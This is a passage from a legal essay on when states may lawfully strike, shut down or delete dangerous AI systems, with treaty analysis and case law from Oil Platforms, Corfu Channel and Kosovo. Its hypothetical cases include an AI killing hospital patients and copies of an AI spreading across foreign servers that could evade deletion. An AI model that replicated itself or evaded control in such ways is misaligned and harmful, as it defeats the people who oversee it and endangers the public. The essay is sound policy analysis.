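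A party should act only as a last resort, after trying trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It can skip all of these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Almost any training run has a completion date, so a state that wanted to act quickly could usually claim this exception. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also deals with enforcement, is more cautious and refers especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

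**Permitted means.** The draft allows cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, military action against AI hardware and the disabling of particular facilities. It does not rank these means, although the requirement of necessity should lead a state to choose the least harmful one that works. Parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This duty is too weak, because the ban on attacking civilian objects has no exception for mission requirements, and two governments cannot make a data centre a military objective by agreeing that its work is dangerous.

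When it begins the operation, or as soon as security permits, the acting party must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This improves on secret sabotage because other states could hold the acting party to what it wrote. The statement does not replace the immediate report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires.

**Termination.** The operation must end when the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the host surrenders or destroys the equipment under verification, or when the acting party decides that the threat has eased, whichever comes first. The draft uses two different abbreviations for the agency, which would give grounds for legal dispute. More seriously, Article XII, unlike Article 51, does not make Security Council measures a reason to stop.

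Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council reviews each operation afterwards and can start enforcement against a party that acted unnecessarily or chose the wrong target. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a strike, so they could end up judging their own operations, much as their vetoes allow them to do at the UN.

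Finally, the parties promise not to treat a Protective Action that meets the treaty's requirements as a provocation, respond to it with sanctions or use it to justify force. But a government whose data centre is about to be hit by missiles will probably think that the strike doesn't meet those requirements.

### States that never signed

Article XII covers projects in states "whether a Party or a non-Party". The inclusion of non-parties is its weakest point in law. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the rules for treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. A non-party therefore cannot violate the proposed treaty's ban on superintelligence, so a violation of the ban cannot be the legal basis for action against that state.

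The parties also cannot authorize each other to attack a state outside the agreement. Each party owes that state a duty under Article 2(4) of the Charter, and two states cannot release each other from a duty owed to a third state. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other agreement, but it may not be needed here. Article XII permits force without requiring it, so a party can comply with both texts by not striking. Article 103 matters more for the promise not to impose sanctions. A Security Council order to sanction the state that struck would override that promise.

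Peremptory norms pose a more serious problem, because a conflict with one could void the whole agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. Under Article 44, the parties cannot remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If Article XII authorised aggression against outsiders, the provisions on inspections and training limits might also be void.

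A court would probably try to avoid that result. Article XII cites the Charter and requires necessity and proportionality, so judges could interpret it as allowing only force that Article 51 already allows. That reading would preserve the treaty, but it would give the acting state in case 2 no added right to use force against a host that had not signed.

Supporters could reply that the legal position would change if nearly every state joined. An agreement among all the Charter's members on how to interpret Article 51 would carry great weight, and even a peremptory norm can change if the international community as a whole accepts a new one. A government lawyer might still advise against relying on this argument to justify a strike, because the states that stay out are the ones most likely to be bombed, and their refusal shows that agreement is missing. A binding Security Council resolution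 would be a safer way to impose obligations on those states. The Council did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. If China and the United States led the effort, only Russia, France and the United Kingdom could still veto such a resolution.

### Whether a state can take back its advance consent

The treaty has a stronger legal basis between parties, because the host has consented to force. But the host may have consented years earlier and may object strongly when force is used.

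States have agreed to intervention by treaty before. The African Union's founding act of 2000 gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, partly on this basis. Burundi called it an invasion force, and the following month the Union's leaders decided not to send it without the government's agreement. They may have been avoiding a fight more than interpreting the law, but the episode suggests that consent given in a treaty is of little use if the government later resists.

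Cyprus shows another risk of consenting to intervention in advance. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, it accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey invoked this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether "action" included force, and whether such a clause could be valid if it did. Article XII is clearer about force and forbids permanent occupation, but the government carrying out the operation would be the first to interpret both provisions.

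A host could also try to escape its obligations by leaving the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. If the AI treaty had the same rule and the host in case 2 withdrew today, it would still be bound when the system was finished on day 21, so its training run would clearly be a breach. Whether its advance consent to force would also survive is disputed. One view is that a state can limit its own sovereignty by treaty and must follow the treaty's rules to get it back. The other is that consent must exist when the force is used, so a strike over the host's objection would be unlawful even though the host broke its promise by objecting. The second view seems safer for missile strikes, because under the first a government could give up its people's protection from bombardment and a later government could not restore it while the treaty still bound the state.

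### What the parties could lawfully agree

A treaty would still help the acting state a good deal, mostly by allowing measures short of a strike. Above all, it would make a dangerous training run a clear breach of an obligation, which the acting state lacks in case 2. Under Article 42 of the rules on state responsibility, a state counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the other states bound by the obligation. The International Law Commission had in mind disarmament treaties, under which one party's cheating makes it pointless for the others to comply. A secret superintelligence project fits this description well. Every other party could then take countermeasures without having to prove that it was the system's most likely victim.

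The parties could also agree on technical controls before any crisis. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that show whether they are training a new system or running an old one. Other designs include off-switches that several states control together. A host that accepts such a switch has consented to a specific, limited act, and using the switch should cause little physical damage.

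| Measure | Party that still agrees | Party that now objects | State outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips and cloud services | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
| Inspecting data centres | Lawful | The refusal is a breach and opens the way to countermeasures | Needs that state's consent or a Security Council decision |
| Remote shutdown below the level of force | Lawful within the agreed limits | Probably lawful as a countermeasure if the conditions are met | Only if the state has broken some other rule, or under the plea of necessity |
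| Missile strike | Possible in law, but the host would hardly need one | Disputed, and probably unlawful without self-defence or the Security Council | Unlawful without self-defence or the Security Council |

The draft is less useful for case 1 than for case 2. Article XII deals with superintelligence, but a system that disables hospitals may be far less capable. A separate clause on AI systems that are already causing harm would be easier to negotiate, because governments would not have to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is.

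Such a clause could help most in case 3. The five hosts could agree in advance that, if one of them does not answer a warning within an hour, a foreign team may delete copies of a specified system from that host's servers. With that consent in place, the acting state could delete the copy in host D, which has not replied, without relying on the unwilling or unable doctrine or the plea of necessity. Host E, which knows about its copy and leaves it running, could still object, and the acting state would then have to justify deleting that copy as a countermeasure.

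## How the action would be judged afterwards

If the acting state says it stopped the AI in self-defence, Article 51 requires it to report this to the Security Council "immediately". The article does not specify what the report must contain. Governments usually send a letter to the Council's president, and the UN publishes it, often within days.

### The letter to the Security Council

The United States sent one such letter five days after its June 2025 strikes on Iran and another ten days after its campaign began in February 2026. In the first, which the UN Security Council published, it named the three nuclear sites it hit, stated its aim, asserted that the strikes were necessary and proportionate, and reserved the right to do more. Finucane, who used to help draft such letters, objects in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that neither letter specifies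 which armed attack on Israel the United States was responding to. The first mentions missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024, but the American strikes came more than eight months later. The acting state in case 1 could easily be more specific, since it can cite forty deaths, a cause and a location.

Most of the self-defense reports that states submit under Article 51 contain little detail. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green 2015) collected the 200 reports submitted from 1998 to 2013. Only three referred to proportionality, and only one of those seriously tried to show that the response was proportionate. Iraq sent 106 of the 200, so the figures partly reflect one government's habits.

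Failing to report has milder consequences than the word "immediately" suggests. Most writers think it does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, because a state that was attacked should not lose its rights just because it did not file a report. Governments seem to agree. The Netherlands, for instance, supported Turkey's unreported operation against Kurdish fighters in 2008. Green found no state arguing that a late report alone invalidated a claim. However, judges may treat a failure to report as a sign that the state did not believe its own claim, as they did in the Nicaragua case.

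The letter can also hurt the state that sends it. When the International Court of Justice examined American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it took the American legal claim from the letters to the Council, although it also had the later court pleadings. A court may therefore judge a government by a careless first explanation years later. In case 3, a detailed letter might also help surviving copies of the AI evade deletion. The acting state could send a short notice at once and a full account after the last copy is gone.

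A state that thinks its remote shutdown was not a use of force has a reason not to cite Article 51, since claiming self-defence suggests that the shutdown was one. The state can still write to the Security Council and plead necessity.

The host state will send its own account of the action. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, the Iranian government wrote in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that preventive force without an armed attack is "a clear act of aggression", and that the alleged nuclear threat had no credible basis.

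### What the Council and the General Assembly can do

A report does not trigger a Council meeting. The members' legal advisers usually discuss it informally, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), and often nothing more happens. The host state is more likely to force a debate by asking for an urgent meeting, as Iran did in 2026.

The Security Council may condemn the strike, as it did after Osirak, or it may ignore the strike and judge only what the host state does next. Its March 2026 resolution called Iran's attacks on neighbouring states a breach of international law. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) notes that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, and 135 states co-sponsored the text, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security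 Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026). A Russian draft that called for a general ceasefire got only four votes.

An unlawful strike can give the host state a right to use force in self-defence, even if no resolution condemns the strike. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's immediate response against Israeli military installations and American forces in the region began as lawful self-defence. The same reasoning would apply to a host whose data centre had just been bombed, as long as its response was necessary and proportionate. The host's right to respond is probably a more serious consequence for the acting state than a critical resolution.

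If a permanent member vetoes a resolution, the General Assembly debates the matter within ten working days, under a rule it adopted in 2022. Russia and China vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April 2026, and the Assembly met on 16 April. In the United Nations' *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*, China's ambassador defends the veto by saying that resolutions "must not provide a veneer of legitimacy for unauthorised military operations". A draft that fails only because it gets fewer than nine votes, like the Russian draft, does not trigger this debate.

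The Assembly can also pass its own resolution, which no state can veto. In 1983, after the United States vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Grenada, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show what governments think the law is.

### Why many cases would never reach a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can consent after the strike, but a state that expects to lose has little reason to do so. They can also accept the court's jurisdiction in advance, but fewer than half of the UN's members have done this, often with exceptions for military matters. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has. The court held in 2006 that it has no jurisdiction without consent, even when a state is accused of breaching a peremptory norm.

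The remaining way to bring a case is under a treaty on another subject that gives the court jurisdiction over disputes. In the Oil Platforms case, Iran relied on its 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States, so the judges had to decide whether the American attacks had interfered with freedom of commerce between the two countries.

The International Court of Justice found in 2003 that self-defence did not justify the American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, but it still rejected Iran's claim for compensation. It did so because the first platforms were under repair and not producing oil when they were attacked, and by the second attack an American embargo had ended the oil trade between the two countries. Judge Higgins objected in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2003) that the majority had replaced the rules of the treaty between Iran and the United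 States with the general law on force, when it should only have used that law to interpret them.

A host state with a similar treaty might do better than Iran in case 1 if the destroyed data centre sold cloud services to customers in the acting state. In case 2, a laboratory that only trains a model may have no such trade, so the host state's claim could fail for the same reason as Iran's.

The General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, which does not need the acting state's consent. The opinion would not be binding, and if the Assembly asked an abstract question about Article 51, the judges might avoid ruling on the particular strike.

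### Proving the attack and the choice of target

The Oil Platforms case is the closest guide to what a court would look for after a strike on a data centre. American warships attacked three offshore oil complexes in October 1987 and April 1988. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) says Iran's national oil company owned the complexes and ran them commercially. The United States said it was responding to a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine that had damaged one of its warships.

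The United States had the burden of proof and failed to show that Iran was behind the missile or the mine. It also had to explain why it attacked those platforms. It said that Iran used them to gather intelligence and direct attacks on shipping, but the judges were not convinced that this activity was significant. They noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but there was no evidence that it had complained about the platforms. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", which did not suggest that destroying it was necessary.

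The acting state in case 1 must therefore prove both that the AI caused the deaths and that it was running in the building the missile hit. The state's warning to the host should identify the data centre, as a general warning about "malicious activity" would not be enough. The judges also held, in a passage Roscini quotes, that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for any "measure of discretion".

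The judges never specified how strong the proof had to be, and Judge Higgins criticized this too. She thought there was at least general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. A government that accuses another of preparing a catastrophe should therefore expect judges to require strong evidence.

### When the strike destroys the evidence

A state that strikes an AI system may destroy the best proof of its case, because the evidence that the system was dangerous is mostly data and could all be lost in a fire. After an air strike on a reactor, by contrast, inspectors can still take samples from the ruins.

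Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines partly to secure them as evidence before anybody could remove them. In the Corfu Channel case, it argued that international law allowed it to intervene for this purpose. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument, calling the alleged right "the manifestation of a policy of force", but it still relied on what the sweep had found.

A court might accept logs or test results that the acting state had copied from the host's servers, even if the intrusion was unlawful. Copying the whole model would preserve more evidence, but it would create another copy of a system that the acting state says nobody can control. A better compromise would be to keep only training logs, test results and digital fingerprints of the model's files. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that lets experts check whether a copy found later is identical.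 The acting state could give this material to a neutral government before the strike.

Judges might be less willing than in the Corfu case to accept circumstantial evidence from a state that had destroyed the direct evidence. If the host has a backup, the host controls the best evidence, and the court can ask for it. A refusal does not automatically count against a party. Britain refused to produce secret naval orders in the Corfu case, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion. Secrecy is much riskier for the party with the burden of proof, because evidence it withholds cannot help it meet that burden.

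### A false alarm in case 2

Suppose the acting state bombs the data centre in case 2 on day 20 and kills twelve technicians. The host restores a backup, finishes the training elsewhere and invites foreign experts to test the system. It turns out to be an ordinary research assistant that stops when told to.

Finding that the system was never going to attack does not prove that the intelligence agencies were careless. If they had correctly put the chance of an attack at 9%, as in the earlier example, about ten of every eleven such strikes would hit a system that was never going to attack. They should have expected this outcome, and that is a strong reason not to allow strikes when the chance of an attack is this low.

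The state also cannot escape responsibility by calling the strike an honest mistake. A mistake about the facts can help only if the strike would have been lawful on the facts as the state believed them to be. In case 2, the agencies believed that nobody could control the system. Even if that had been true, the state would not have faced an imminent armed attack, so its mistake was about the law.

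In a variation on these facts, the agencies intercept an order to release the finished system on day 21 against the acting state's power grid, and later discover that a third state forged it. If the order had been genuine, a strike on day 20 could have been lawful under the imminence reading of self-defence. Because the order was forged, it matters whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state.

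A state may strike because it reasonably believes an AI is about to carry out an armed attack, then learn that no attack was coming. On the stricter view, its mistake does not make the strike lawful, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This view puts the risk of error on the state that chose to use force, not on the people it bombed. The other view is that governments have to act on what they know. The Tallinn Manual, for example, judges a decision to use self-defence on the information available at the time, so later discoveries do not make a reasonable decision unlawful.

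State practice gives the lenient view some support. In July 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability. Milanovic tentatively concludes from this practice that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake when a state has to react without time to deliberate.

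That limit seems right. A captain who sees an aircraft approaching has minutes, but the acting state had almost three weeks. If it intercepted the forged order on day 5, it should have confronted the host and looked for a second source. The state would have a much better argument if the order had arrived only a few hours before the last chance to strike.

The American missile strike that destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in August 1998 shows how little may happen after an attack on a suspected weapons plant. The United States said the factory was linked to nerve gas production, relying largely on a soil sample, and reported the strike under Article 51. Others soon disputed the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council never did. The factory's owner sued in the United States, where the courts held that the decision to strike was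 a political question they could not review.

### Errors by the acting state's own AI

The acting state may have relied on an AI to detect the threat, or let one respond automatically. For example, a navy's armed underwater drones might mistake two lawfully passing foreign warships for attackers and sink them. If any mistaken use of force is unlawful, the state is responsible no matter how carefully it tested the drones.

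One proposal would instead ask whether the state acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. The state would have to show that it had used enough good data, tested the system under realistic conditions and reviewed whether it could comply with the law. Because errors in this field are so costly, the proposal would add further checks:

- very high confidence in the system's performance before anyone deploys it;
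- friendly hackers who try to break into it;
- trials against another AI that tries to provoke or deceive it.

If governments think ordinary reasonableness does not require all this, the proposal's fallback is a stricter standard, "abundance of caution". The drones would probably fail it, since thorough testing should have revealed how they reacted to passing warships.

The stricter standard is better, mainly because it is hard to judge what is "reasonable" when few states have used such systems. Roscini points out that relatively few armed attacks have occurred since 1945 and that their circumstances vary widely, so a forecasting system has little data to learn from. Roscini also thinks an AI's estimate of a 90% chance of attack is not enough unless it comes with the reasons for it.

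Deliberate deception makes it harder to assign responsibility. If the third state in the false-alarm example had corrupted the acting state's warning system instead of forging an order, the acting state might be excused, provided it had protected and tested the system properly. The third state could be responsible for the resulting force if it foresaw that its interference might cause a strike. In either case, the acting state should contact the host at once, share the forensic evidence and switch off the warning system until it has retested it.

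### Compensation

A state that breaks international law must make full reparation. It should restore what it can, pay for the remaining damage and, where money is not enough, acknowledge the breach or apologise. In practice, the victim may wait decades and receive much less than it asks for.

Congo sued Uganda in 1999, and the International Court of Justice found in 2005 that Uganda had used force unlawfully. The two governments failed to agree on compensation, so in February 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. Congo had asked for about $11 billion. The award included $225 million for harm to people, including deaths, rape and displacement, according to UN Geneva's *UN’s top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). Payment was set at $65 million a year for five years, with the last instalment due on 1 September 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory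 Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

The judges awarded a rough total for each kind of harm because much of the detailed evidence was missing. A host state might therefore still succeed in its claim even if its records burned with its data centre.

Equipment is much easier to value than the harm in Congo. If a strike destroyed 100,000 AI chips worth $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.1 billion, more than nine times the award for the years-long war in Congo. The host might also claim lost profits, but it would have to prove that an unfinished model would have earned them.

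A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation. Article 27 of the rules on state responsibility leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss" and does not say when compensation is due or how much. In the Danube dams case, Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The arbitral tribunals that disagreed about Argentina's plea also disagreed about compensation. One thought Argentina would owe it even if the plea succeeded, while the other made investors bear their losses for the period of necessity.

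In case 3, the acting state should offer to pay host D for any damage to the server when deleting the AI. D did nothing wrong, and the cost is tiny compared with the harm avoided. The same reasoning applies when a state makes a reasonable mistake. Even if the law excuses the mistake, it is at least arguable that the state must pay for the damage. Excusing the mistake but requiring payment would protect governments that act carefully in an emergency without leaving their victims to bear the loss.

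### Whether leaders could face trial

States pay compensation, but the crime of aggression applies to individuals who control or direct a state's political or military action. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, an act of aggression is a crime only if its "character, gravity and scale" make it a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. The member states agreed that none of the three is enough on its own.

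Opinio Juris called the June 2025 strikes on Iran "manifest violations" of the Charter, but it used the phrase to mean that the strikes clearly broke the rules, without applying this three-part test. A missile strike on one data centre that kills a few people would be clearly unlawful in case 2, yet its scale might be too small for a criminal conviction. A campaign against every large data centre in the host state could be large enough. A remote shutdown that hurts nobody would be very unlikely to meet the test.

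Prosecution for aggression is unlikely. The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression, or aggression committed on those states' territory, unless the Security Council refers the case, and a permanent member can veto any referral of its own leaders. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are outside the Statute. Member states can opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression, and under a 2017 decision the court also lacks jurisdiction over nationals of members that have not ratified the rules on aggression. Governments met in July 2025 to reconsider these limits but did not remove them.

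### Two lenient verdicts

The judges in the Corfu Channel case did not order Britain to compensate Albania for its minesweeping. They held that declaring that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty was sufficient satisfaction. Eight months later, they ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the damaged ships and the dead and injured sailors.

If host E knowingly leaves a dangerous AI running and an acting state remotely deletes it from E's server, the acting state could hope for a similar result. Like Britain, it would have removed a real danger and caused little damage. The comparison is much weaker for a missile strike, because Britain's minesweepers killed nobody and Albania had no lawful use for the mines.

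NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict, caused far more harm but also drew a sympathetic verdict. The Security Council had not authorised it, but a Russian draft resolution demanding that it stop received only three votes. In 2000, an independent commission set up by Sweden's prime minister called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal without the Council's approval, but the commission thought it was justified because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression.

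The commission's verdict had no legal force, and it came after people could see what had been happening in Kosovo. If the acting state in case 2 prevents a disaster, the danger may never become visible, and other governments will have to weigh it against a ruined building.

### Tolerating a breach or writing a new exception

Some lawyers conclude that the rule should stay as it is and that other states should show leniency when a state breaks it for a very good reason. The acting state then risks condemnation, compensation and retaliation, so it has a strong reason to be sure before it acts. A written exception would reduce that risk for every state, including those looking for a pretext. Mexico counted at least 78 claims of self-defence under Article 51 between 2021 and early 2025, so states do not appear reluctant to use the exceptions they already have. Defining "dangerous AI" would also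 be difficult, and a definition wide enough to cover an unexpected emergency would cover many ordinary projects.

The argument for a new exception is that leniency depends on power and luck. An influential government can expect understanding for a strike that might bring sanctions on a weak one acting on the same evidence. If two governments strike on identical evidence and only one target proves dangerous, the government that struck it tends to look prescient and the other reckless. Under an exception, both could be judged by what they knew and required to report their actions, preserve evidence and pay compensation. Without one, law-abiding governments might hesitate in a real emergency when reckless ones would not. The Kosovo commission itself disliked the gap between legality and legitimacy and proposed principles for closing it.

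For missile strikes, it is safer to keep the act illegal and sometimes tolerate it than to create a legal exception. The harm is irreversible, false alarms may be common, and rivals could immediately invoke any exception made for one state's strike. Fear of condemnation will not stop a government convinced that its people are about to die, but it may make that government recheck its evidence. For deleting a copy from a rented server, the argument for clear rules is stronger, because mistakes do less harm and states can specify the permitted act precisely. In both cases the acting state should offer compensation without waiting for a court to order it.

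### The records the acting state would need

Whichever court or council reviews the operation, a government needs documents that it wrote at the time, including those that record doubts, because it cannot reconstruct its reasoning convincingly afterwards.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Intelligence reports with dates, sources, probabilities and dissenting views | The state honestly believed in the threat and had reasonable grounds |
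| Network logs, medical records and technical tests | The AI caused the deaths in case 1, or was likely to attack in case 2 |
| Every warning to the host, with the server addresses and the replies | The host knew about the danger and had a chance to act |
| The alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them | Force was necessary |
| The file on the target, with its other users and the expected casualties | The state chose the right building and limited the harm |
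| The version, test results and inputs of any AI that advised on the decision | The state had good reason to rely on it |
| The orders and the legal advice | The operation had the purpose that the state later claimed |
| Fingerprints and samples held by a neutral party | Nobody altered the evidence after the strike |

The state should keep adding to these records after the operation. In case 1, it would need to record when the AI stopped and when its own forces stopped. If the AI's attacks on hospitals ended at noon but the state's missiles kept landing until evening, the state would have to justify the afternoon strikes separately.
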